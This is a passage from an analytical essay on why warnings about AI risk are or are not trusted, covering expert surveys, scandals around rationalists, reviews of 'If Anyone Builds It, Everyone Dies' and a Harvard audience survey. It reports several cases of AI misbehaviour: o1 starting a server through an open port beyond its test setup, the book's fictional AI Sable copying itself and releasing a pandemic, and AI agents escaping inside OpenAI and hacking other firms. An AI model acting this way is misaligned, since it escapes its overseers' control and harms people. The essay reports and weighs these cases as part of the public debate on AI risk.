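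Most of those researchers came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, a programme for people working on AI risk. Field carried out the survey as an ERA fellow, and ERA paid for it. People often apply for such a fellowship because they are already worried about AI risk.

The survey also asked people to rate their own familiarity with certain terms, but these ratings don't measure whether they understood the arguments. One term was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Asking experts whether they know it comes close to asking whether they have read Yudkowsky. Experts can also accept an idea without knowing the community's name for it. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation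 and control.

Field ran an experiment that bears on the question, in which each expert read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If experts were sceptical mainly because nobody had told them the arguments, the warnings should have changed more minds than the article, but Field found no significant difference.

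This is weak evidence for selection. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, a difference of up to about 0.7 points in their final answers on a five-point scale could easily be chance. A book or a course might also persuade people whom a short extract can't. Still, Field's data give little support to the idea that a good explainer will convert sceptical experts. The much larger AI Impacts survey gives it little support either, since researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as the whole sample.

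### Universities and a new journal

Academics are no longer so reluctant. Saphra told Transformer that AI safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 LessWrong post, says that about a third of that year's best-paper winners at ICML were relevant to safety or alignment. It guesses that someone who attends such conferences would find two or three times as much useful work on the safety of current kinds of AI as someone who only follows the forums and similar channels.

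Recognition from universities could also help the field earn the public's trust. Most American adults trust scientists to act in the public interest, and scientists have earned some of that trust through long training and peer review. AI safety researchers who work outside those institutions can't expect to receive it automatically. Krueger has written that some established academics see people on LessWrong as very confident because they know very little. Most people will never check where a paper was published, but they hear from academics, journalists and officials who might.

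The Alignment Journal is an attempt to combine the forums' speed with the standing of a journal. It began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, along with researchers from independent safety organisations. The journal announces each paper under review so any specialist can volunteer to assess it. A reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses, which would let outsiders see what the experts thought.

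The founders also intend to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Under one Alignment Journal proposal, a reviewer who returned a standard report on a 20-page paper within three weeks would earn $600. Payment should attract experts from neighbouring fields who have no other reason to help, and who would judge the work more independently than the authors' friends. The founders acknowledge that the payments might also look like "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money".

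The journal's money comes from inside the field, mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its scope is work that explains something general about intelligent systems, and it will normally reject tests of particular AI models that offer no theoretical advance. For now, it is also unlikely to consider papers on AI's effects on society, ethics or governance. Mathematicians and statisticians may soon check more of the field's theory, but the ethics researchers and social scientists whom McLean's interviewees wanted to bring in will mostly have to publish elsewhere.

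## Press coverage of the rationalists and the credibility of their warnings

Most people who hear of the rationalists or effective altruists probably do so through the news, not through public peer reviews of alignment papers. Since about 2021, some of the most prominent news stories about them have concerned a quarrel, a fraud and several killings.

### The quarrel over Slate Star Codex

In June 2020 Scott Alexander deleted his blog, Slate Star Codex, because the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was preparing an article about it and planned to print Alexander's surname, which he had kept off the blog. Alexander said this would endanger him and disrupt his work as a psychiatrist. In January 2021 he started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, and revealed his surname himself. The Times published Metz's article a month later.

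Metz presented the blog as a guide to how people in Silicon Valley think. Much of the argument that followed was about race. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty. Gideon Lewis-Kraus had already written in The New Yorker that rationalists "have given safe harbor to some genuinely egregious ideas", including scientific racism, because they would rather refute vile ideas in the open than make them forbidden knowledge.

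The rationalists' willingness to discuss almost anything helped them take AI risk seriously when most academics thought it fringe. It also means that a long discussion on their forums is weak evidence that an idea deserves that much attention. A reader who learns this from a newspaper article has reason to ask how well the argument about AI stood up to criticism, but the article may not include the answer.

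Later portraits were often harsher. In Bloomberg Businessweek in 2023, Ellen Huet reported on women who described sexual misconduct in the community, and wrote that its taste for extremes could give cover to "destructive or despicable behavior". In a 2025 Times article, the Harvard chaplain Greg Epstein said the group would not have to be much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

### FTX and effective altruism

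The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill had encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. As FTX fell, MacAskill wrote that effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means.

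Some critics thought Bankman-Fried's way of reasoning was partly to blame for the collapse of FTX. In an interview months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said that, with some caveats, he would keep playing. Each round raises the average outcome by 2%, or 22% over ten rounds, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 1 in 840.

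Using Bayes' theorem to work out how likely each outcome is doesn't commit a person to playing this game. The person must still decide whether to stake everything on an average. A taste for large bets doesn't explain the crime either, since taking customers' money would have been fraud whatever the odds.

After FTX collapsed, Cowen doubted that people at the Future Fund, its charitable arm, could predict existential risks, because hardly anyone there had foreseen the danger to the fund itself. That failure is a fair reason to distrust a claim of unusually good judgement, but a weaker reason to doubt their warnings about AI, because Bankman-Fried was hiding the problem and professional investors missed it too.

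Effective altruists' own confidence in their community fell modestly. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reports that average satisfaction with the community was 6.99 out of 10 shortly after the collapse and 6.77 a year later. People who had left in disgust were probably less likely to answer the survey.

Effective altruism's reputation suffered again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to the movement, and many people in the technology industry blamed the movement. One of the two, Helen Toner, later said the board had acted because Altman had not been honest with it.

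### The Zizians

In January 2025 a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, died in a shootout after a traffic stop in Vermont. Reporters soon linked the people in the car to the Zizians, a group whose leader, according to the authorities, is the blogger Ziz LaSota. The group had formed around the Bay Area rationalists but turned against their organisations, accusing them of discriminating against transgender people and ignoring animals in their plans for safe AI.

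*A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (The Canadian Press, 2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. Two were members, one of whom died during an attack on a California landlord and the other in the Vermont shootout. The other four were Maland, the parents of a member named Michelle Zajko, and the landlord, who was killed later.

| Defendant | Main charges | Position in late 2026 |
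|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland (federal) | Has pleaded not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania); providing the gun that killed Maland | Denies any part in her parents' deaths |
| Ziz LaSota | Possessing a gun as a fugitive (federal) | Will represent herself; denies that she and her friends are a cult |

Zajko, LaSota and a third person, Daniel Blank, also face trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland. LaSota has decided to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

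The Vermont case has moved slowly. In July 2026, Youngblut's lawyer questioned "the accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing in September was the first in more than a year. The judge said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

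News outlets differ in how much they emphasize AI in this story. The Canadian Press report mentions it once, in a list of the Zizians' apparent interests that also includes veganism, animal rights and gender identity. The Washington Examiner gave AI the most prominence in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026), whose summary attributes to the Zizians "one shared mission: thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence".

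The known circumstances fit the first description better. None of the victims worked on AI. The landlord had been in a rent dispute with tenants, Maland had stopped a car, and the Pennsylvania prosecutor said Zajko was estranged from her parents.

Anna Salamon, the director of CFAR, which runs the rationality workshops, has compared the Zizians' beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. Because the Zizians broke with the rationalists, the killings are poor evidence about the rest of the community. But the community did bring the Zizians together, and the strain of believing that a few people must save humanity has contributed to mental health crises among other rationalists. That strain is a good reason to look after members better, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true, because people would feel much the same strain either way.

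### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), prosecutors allege that he threatened to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

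Moreno-Gama's connection to AI safety is more direct than the Zizians'. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in PauseAI's public chat. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

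An earlier incident shows why campaigners worry about their language. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

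Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence one might expect if they reliably radicalised people. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people who warn about AI often blame a few named companies and say there is much less time to act.

AI safety insiders condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media joked about it or offered to help pay Moreno-Gama's bail. Transformer links the strangers' reaction to anger at unaccountable billionaires. People who cheered for that reason probably weren't thinking about superintelligence or concerned with what the rationalists were like.

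### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a broader reason for distrust than any scandal. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of improving human beings through technology, surpassing human intelligence and spreading into space. Rationalism and effective altruism are the movements of those names, and longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the distant future.

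In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members, donors and a history that leads back to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that the same hopes of utopia drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, even among people who call it dangerous. They object to building it at all, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, and would prefer systems built for specific tasks. They also think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI companies are harming now.

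Critics of the acronym complain that it groups together people who disagree with each other. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, while some transhumanists want it as soon as possible. Many effective altruists work on malaria and have no interest in colonising space. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, has likened the critique to a conspiracy theory. A historical link to eugenics is also weak evidence against an idea. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and nobody thinks this makes significance tests invalid.

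The claim about the race has better support. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Daniel Filan, one of the safety experts McLean interviewed, said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. The warnings seem to have encouraged some people to build the technology. That is a serious criticism of the community's strategy, but it doesn't show that the technology is safe.

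### Judging a claim by its source

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the *genetic fallacy*. Someone who has checked every step of an argument doesn't need to consider its author's character, but few people can do this for AI risk. Even a careful reader of Carlsmith's report has to rely on Carlsmith's judgement for some of the probabilities and trust him not to have left out inconvenient facts.

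For everyone else, a warning is testimony, and they can reasonably ask how reliable the witness is. Suppose a woman starts with a credence of 10% that AI is seriously dangerous. She then hears a warning from a group she trusts, which she thinks is four times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her credence rises to 31%. If a scandal persuades her that the group is only twice as likely to give the warning if the danger is real, her credence should fall to 18%. If she decides that the group would say the same thing whatever the facts, it should return to 10%.

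A reader who put the risk at 10% before hearing the warning has no reason to go lower unless, like one of Jaynes's listeners, she thinks the warning is more likely when there is no danger. If someone concludes that AI must be safe because a cult fears it, they are treating an unreliable source as one that is reliably wrong.

Different scandals should also move the ratio by different amounts. Evidence that people deceive others about money, or exaggerate to raise it, bears directly on whether to believe them, but their living arrangements are almost irrelevant. In McLean's study, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, described a harder problem: outsiders struggle to trust people's stated motives when those motives lead to the same actions as deliberately pursuing power.

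A listener who distrusts the rationalists can still give weight to Hinton and Bengio, who made their reputations outside that community. Their testimony is less independent, though, to the extent that they learned the arguments from the rationalists.

### How many people have heard of them

Coverage can damage a group's reputation only among people who have heard of the group. YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* argues that this figure is almost certainly wrong, because people often claim to recognise things they don't. In an earlier survey of 6,130 people, 19% said they had heard of the movement, but only 2.6% seemed to know of it after the strictest checks.

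More recent figures are lower still. *Wave 2 of Pulse*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, reports on a survey of about 5,600 American adults in early 2025. Of these, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but the researchers judged that only 1% to 2% really had. Even if learning about the movement cut support for AI safety by 30 percentage points among that 2%, national support would fall by only 0.6 points.

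Few people connected the movement with FTX either. In an earlier survey, only 18 of the 233 people who said they had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when describing what it was or how they had come across it. Others may have known about the scandal without mentioning it.

The early 2025 survey also provides a rough test of whether the Zizian coverage affected public concern about AI. The researchers asked Americans about AI in the summer of 2024 and again between February and April 2025, just after the Vermont shooting. Agreement that AI poses a significant danger barely changed. However, the survey didn't record who had seen the coverage, and a person can remember an "AI doomsday cult" without knowing the words "rationalist" or "effective altruism".

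A simpler version of the bottleneck hypothesis, that people ignore warnings from those unlike themselves, also fits the evidence poorly. Men dominate the AI safety community, yet surveys have found that American women expect more harm from AI than men do and are more likely to support a pause.

Damage to the community's reputation probably matters more among journalists, officials and technology executives, who have heard of it. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that people in Silicon Valley see effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", a senator known for wanting to restrain big business, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Outside these groups, the usual response is "Who are you guys?", according to Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety.

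This is anecdotal, but losing the trust of even a few hundred officials and reporters can do a lot of damage, because they decide which experts testify to legislatures and appear in the news. If they stop listening, a warning may not reach people who have never heard of the rationalists and would have had no objection to them.

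## The founders' appeal to general readers in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky addressed the public directly in March 2023 with an essay in TIME magazine. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs and wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it, even at some risk of nuclear war. The essay helped bring the argument about AI to a mainstream audience, and a reporter soon raised the subject at a White House press briefing. A headline in Vice described him as an AI theorist who thought nuclear war was preferable to developing advanced AI.

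In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the community's most direct attempt to persuade general readers. The book has 233 pages before the references and starts with AI, whereas Yudkowsky's essays of the 2000s took readers through hundreds of pages on evidence first. It became a New York Times bestseller. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) listed admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio.

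### The argument and the story of Sable

The book's argument starts from how companies make AI, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. Engineers begin with billions of random numbers, and a computer repeatedly adjusts each one slightly, according to whether it made the right answer more likely. The finished model works, but the engineers didn't write out its behaviour, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

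They then argue that training can't reliably give a system the goals its makers want. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. Once people understood enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win people's approval might have a different goal, one that coincided with approval only during training. With more power, it could pursue that goal in a form that does people no good.

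Yudkowsky and Soares also expect capable systems to be persistent, because persistence helps them succeed in training. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files from a server that the programmers had forgotten to start. It found an open port, started the server and completed the task. Yudkowsky and Soares say that o1 behaved as if it "wanted" to succeed, in the same sense that a chess program wants to win. A superintelligence might destroy what people need without hating them, just as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land.

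If this is right, the first attempt to control a superintelligence has to work, since nobody would survive to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think no existing plan comes close, so they want a worldwide ban, set by treaty. An international authority would monitor any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best AI chips, and publishing research on more powerful methods would be illegal. They still propose airstrikes as a last resort, but in the book other countries first tell a country outside the treaty that they are frightened and invite it to join on equal terms.

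Much of the book is storytelling. Chapters open with parables, and three chapters follow an imaginary AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, becomes a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story to show readers how a computer program could hurt anybody, not as a forecast.

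The story's detail is risky, because a reader who finds one episode silly may reject the whole argument. Yudkowsky and Soares try to reduce this risk by having Sable attempt several things at once, so that the plot doesn't depend on any one of them.

Kraus thinks the people in the story are implausibly careless. Nobody tests Sable properly, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Events in 2026 give each side some support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI did not begin to explain this until the end of that month. This looks like the carelessness in the story. But outsiders learned within weeks that AI agents were responsible.

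### Certainty in place of a credence

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They attach no probability to this, which is odd for leading members of a community that likes people to state their confidence in numbers. In 2021, Soares gave numerical answers to Carlsmith's questions that imply a risk of about 81% once dangerous systems can be built, although Carlsmith was asking about machines that could be much weaker than a superintelligence.

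Yudkowsky's dislike of "p(doom)" may explain part of the choice. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he first objects that an estimate should depend on what people do. The book's title meets this requirement, because it concerns what happens if somebody builds the machine and leaves open whether anybody will. He also says he avoids forcing his intuitions into numbers because doing so may distort them.

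He has made exceptions. Kraus reports that he once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Under the logarithmic scoring rule that Yudkowsky taught his readers, someone who says 99.5% and is wrong loses about 7.6 points, while someone who claims certainty and is wrong loses infinitely many. A reader can't tell from the words "everyone dies" whether the authors are claiming 99.5% or certainty.

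The book's online supplement includes a lesson on scoring uncertain predictions, which people who read only the printed book will miss. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* asks the reader to imagine rewarding an AI according to how high a number it gave the right answer. The AI would soon learn to give every answer an enormous number. Yudkowsky solved this problem in his earlier essay with the lump of clay.

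*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* justifies its confidence by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, a distinction reflected in the title of its introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". It is hard to predict when someone will build a superintelligence or how it would defeat people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict who would win. Similarly, anybody playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves it will play. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes a similar comparison with physics, where "we know where almost all paths lead" even if the exact path is impossible to calculate. He likes the approach but thinks the comparison hints at the certainty of a natural law.

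The reasoning is sound when there are many separate routes to the same end. Suppose a superintelligence has ten independent ways to defeat humanity, each with only a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 97%. But all ten matter only if the system's goals conflict with people's. If the chance of that is 60%, the overall chance of defeat falls to 58%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 60%.

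The chess comparison supports only part of the argument. People trust Stockfish to win partly because it has played a great many games, and nobody has a similar record for the goals of superintelligent machines.

Yudkowsky has made a serious mistake before. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) points out that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The difficulty of predicting dates doesn't fully explain the mistake, because he was also confident about which technology would do it. The reviewer still thought that a person could be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial predictor of doom, and be right this time.

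### Objections to the argument

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives the most useful account of the dispute. Its reviewer agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. She accepts that a superintelligence with its own plans could kill everyone, and she compares people's schemes for containing one to her five-year-old's attempts to deceive a parent, which fail because the child doesn't know what reveals the deception. But she finds that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend two premises they rely on. One is that nobody can build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions without also giving it long-term goals. The other is that waiting for clearer warning signs makes no sense.

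A sceptic could dispute the first of these premises by saying that language models only predict text. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers design and can understand. The o1 example counts against this, because no engineer had written instructions for starting a forgotten server. But o1 was persisting at an assigned task, which falls short of having long-term goals of its own.

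Kraus questions the comparison with evolution because AI companies constantly pause training, check how their models behave and change the process, which no engineer could do with evolution. He also hopes that moderately capable AI systems could help researchers make later ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any AI able to solve that problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

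Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty makes sense only if AI goes quickly from less than human ability to far more, a jump known as "fast takeoff". If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from mistakes on weaker systems. Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and no real defence. Yudkowsky has told her that his argument doesn't need it. He has responded online to the hope of gradual learning by arguing that an AI too weak to kill everyone is a poor test of one that could, much as tests on Earth can't show that a spacecraft will survive near Mars.

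Gradual progress would help, but it wouldn't guarantee safety. If engineers have to carry their methods through ten generations of AI, and each step has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, there is a 40% chance of at least one such fault. Whether it would be fatal depends on how powerful the system is by then and whether other systems or people could stop it.

Collier, a rationalist herself, makes her sharpest criticism in Yudkowsky and Soares's own vocabulary, calling them "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to build AI by hand and concluded that its values would be alien to humans. Companies now grow AI from human writing, and he has reached the same conclusion. If he would have been just as confident either way, the fact that AI is grown has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't be evidence for his view.

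A fair reply is that two different methods can both be dangerous, so a person could keep the same conclusion without being stubborn. But then the chapter on how companies grow AI isn't the real reason to believe it, and a new reader can't know that.

Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general audiences, although they are much less certain of its thesis than Yudkowsky and Soares are. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson goes further in a blog post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where he admits that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares did and writes that "the least I can do is update".

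### Objections to the manner

Other reviewers disliked how the authors make their case. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* accepts that AI developers must stop at some point until they know how to make advanced AI safe, but he calls the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". One parable opens by assuring readers that "nothing like this ever happened, it being just a parable". He also thinks the authors describe their policies in the most shocking way possible. He points out that all treaties ultimately rest on some threat of force, so the authors could have said that without mentioning the bombing of data centres.

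He acknowledges that even some hostile reviewers found the book very readable. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus notes that Max Tegmark called the book the most important of the decade, while the New York Times reviewer compared it to Scientology.

In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they wrote the book to stand on its own and left many details, including answers to particular objections, for their website. The reviewer in The Argument found it exasperating to have to check the notes for missing steps. The book's presentation is hard to separate from its argument here, because an answer that most readers never see can't persuade them.

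*The end is nigh*, the review in The Spectator, is better evidence of a communication bottleneck. It introduces Yudkowsky through his Harry Potter novel, which it says inspired both Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Ziz. The reviewer then turns to the book's argument, which he calls urgent but poorly developed. Readers learn of the fraud and killings associated with Ellison and Ziz first, and may well trust what follows less. It is unclear whether the reviewer would have liked the same book better from a different author.

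### The evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Soares and Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, surveyed a live audience there on its response to the book's argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better. The audience asked questions at the end.

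About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. Using the middle of each range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Heard the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) | Published likelihood ratio | Ratio if every rate of upward movement is equally likely beforehand |
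|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 | 512 | 51 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 | 18 | 4.5 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 | 13 | 3.6 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 6 | +6 | 3,734 | 588 |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing at all.

The likelihood ratios reflect Kestin and Soares's Bayesian background. Most researchers would have reported only p-values, which come from Fisher's tradition, but Kestin and Soares report both. To calculate the ratio for the newcomers, they ignore the six people who didn't move and look at the nine who did. If moving up and moving down were equally likely, the chance that all nine would move up is (½)⁹, or 1 in 512. The rival hypothesis that best fits the data is that everyone who moves will move up, which gives the result a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore 512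 to 1.

The ratio adds no information beyond the p-value for the same group. The published p-value of 0.002 is 1/512, rounded, and the ratio is the reciprocal of that fraction.

This method also favors the rival hypothesis, because the authors chose that hypothesis after seeing the results. Under this method, a single person moving up would count as 2 to 1 evidence for the rival, and no result could count against it. A Bayesian would normally say beforehand how likely each rate of upward movement is. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average probability that all nine people move up is 1 in 10. Dividing that by 1 in 512 gives about 51 to 1, which is still strong evidence that newcomers tended to move up. The same change reduces the experts' ratio from 4 to 1 to 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

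Neither calculation shows why people moved. They may have found the argument convincing, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Under either explanation, newcomers would mostly move up, so the result hardly favours one over the other. The survey was anonymous, which should have reduced the pressure. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and no later survey checked whether the change lasted.

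The audience was also self-selected, and the matched results leave out about half of those present. Soares had an obvious stake, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure, but a larger likelihood ratio wouldn't correct for those or for Soares's stake.

Kestin and Soares found no significant difference before the talk between the estimates of newcomers and those of people who had often heard the arguments. If the arguments simply persuaded people, those who had heard them often should have started with higher estimates. Perhaps the effect wears off, or people later hear good counterarguments. It is also possible that newcomers who thought the risk was small stayed at home.

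The newcomers did not adopt the book's conclusion either. Someone who starts at 50% and moves up 12 points has treated the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. After the talk, 35% of the whole audience still put the risk below 40%, even though the question assumed that nobody would interfere with the companies. Soares seems to have convinced some people that the danger was greater than they had thought, which is a much weaker claim than "everyone dies".

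### Politicians and protests

In April 2022, in a post that was nominally an April Fool's joke, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's survival was "unattainable" and that people should aim to die with dignity. The last part of the book is more hopeful. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Cold War and ozone depletion as dangers that people managed to control, and they ask politicians to signal that they would support a treaty. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress.

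Yudkowsky thinks a demand for a ban is easier to take seriously than a modest request. The reviewer in The Argument describes his view that it sounds insane to tell people AI might end all life and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. She also gives his best answer to people who doubt his certainty, which is that a plane with an even chance of crashing should be grounded before engineers investigate. But this answer works just as well for someone who puts the risk at 50%, so the case for a ban doesn't require the unqualified claim in the book's title.

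Soares has also spoken at protests. In March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), nearly 200 people marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that each company promise to pause if all the leading companies did. This demand is smaller than the book's, and a company could agree to it without falling behind its rivals. Before another march in July, the organiser Trazzi said he expected Soares and other speakers from the previous protest to return. He also expected about 200 people from 13 groups, and quoted Scott Alexander's joke that half the participants came "from our conspiracy" and the rest from groups opposed to data centres.

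Such coalitions could ease the bottleneck by bringing in people who have never read LessWrong, but insiders' habits are hard to lose. In November 2026 protesters gathered at Anthropic's stock market launch to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can build more capable AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, thought it well attended and energetic, but he also thought a reporter would have seen a family squabble. Some of the signs puzzled him. One read "What did METR see?", which makes sense only to people who follow AI evaluations. Another read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", as if Anthropic were a friend who had let the protesters down. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that he meant only recursive self-improvement.

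## The 2023 extinction statement and later tests of public messages

On 30 May 2023, two years before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, a San Francisco non-profit called the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers.

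The statement contains no probability, no date, no policy and no account of how AI might kill people, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign it. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. He kept the statement to 22 words because he thought a list of 30 proposals would dilute the message.

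An open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. The shorter statement contained no specific request to those companies, which probably made it easier for their executives to sign.

In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers say they also hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the danger seriously. Common knowledge is the condition in Aumann's theorem. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the industry had voiced their fears only in private, so even insiders thought there were just a few "doomers". A researcher who worries about ridicule can speak more freely once she knows her colleagues have seen Hinton's name on the list.

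The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, and it then passed to employees of the AI companies. More than 350 people had signed by the day of its release. Some of them probably knew who had already agreed, so their signatures are weaker evidence than 350 independent opinions would be.

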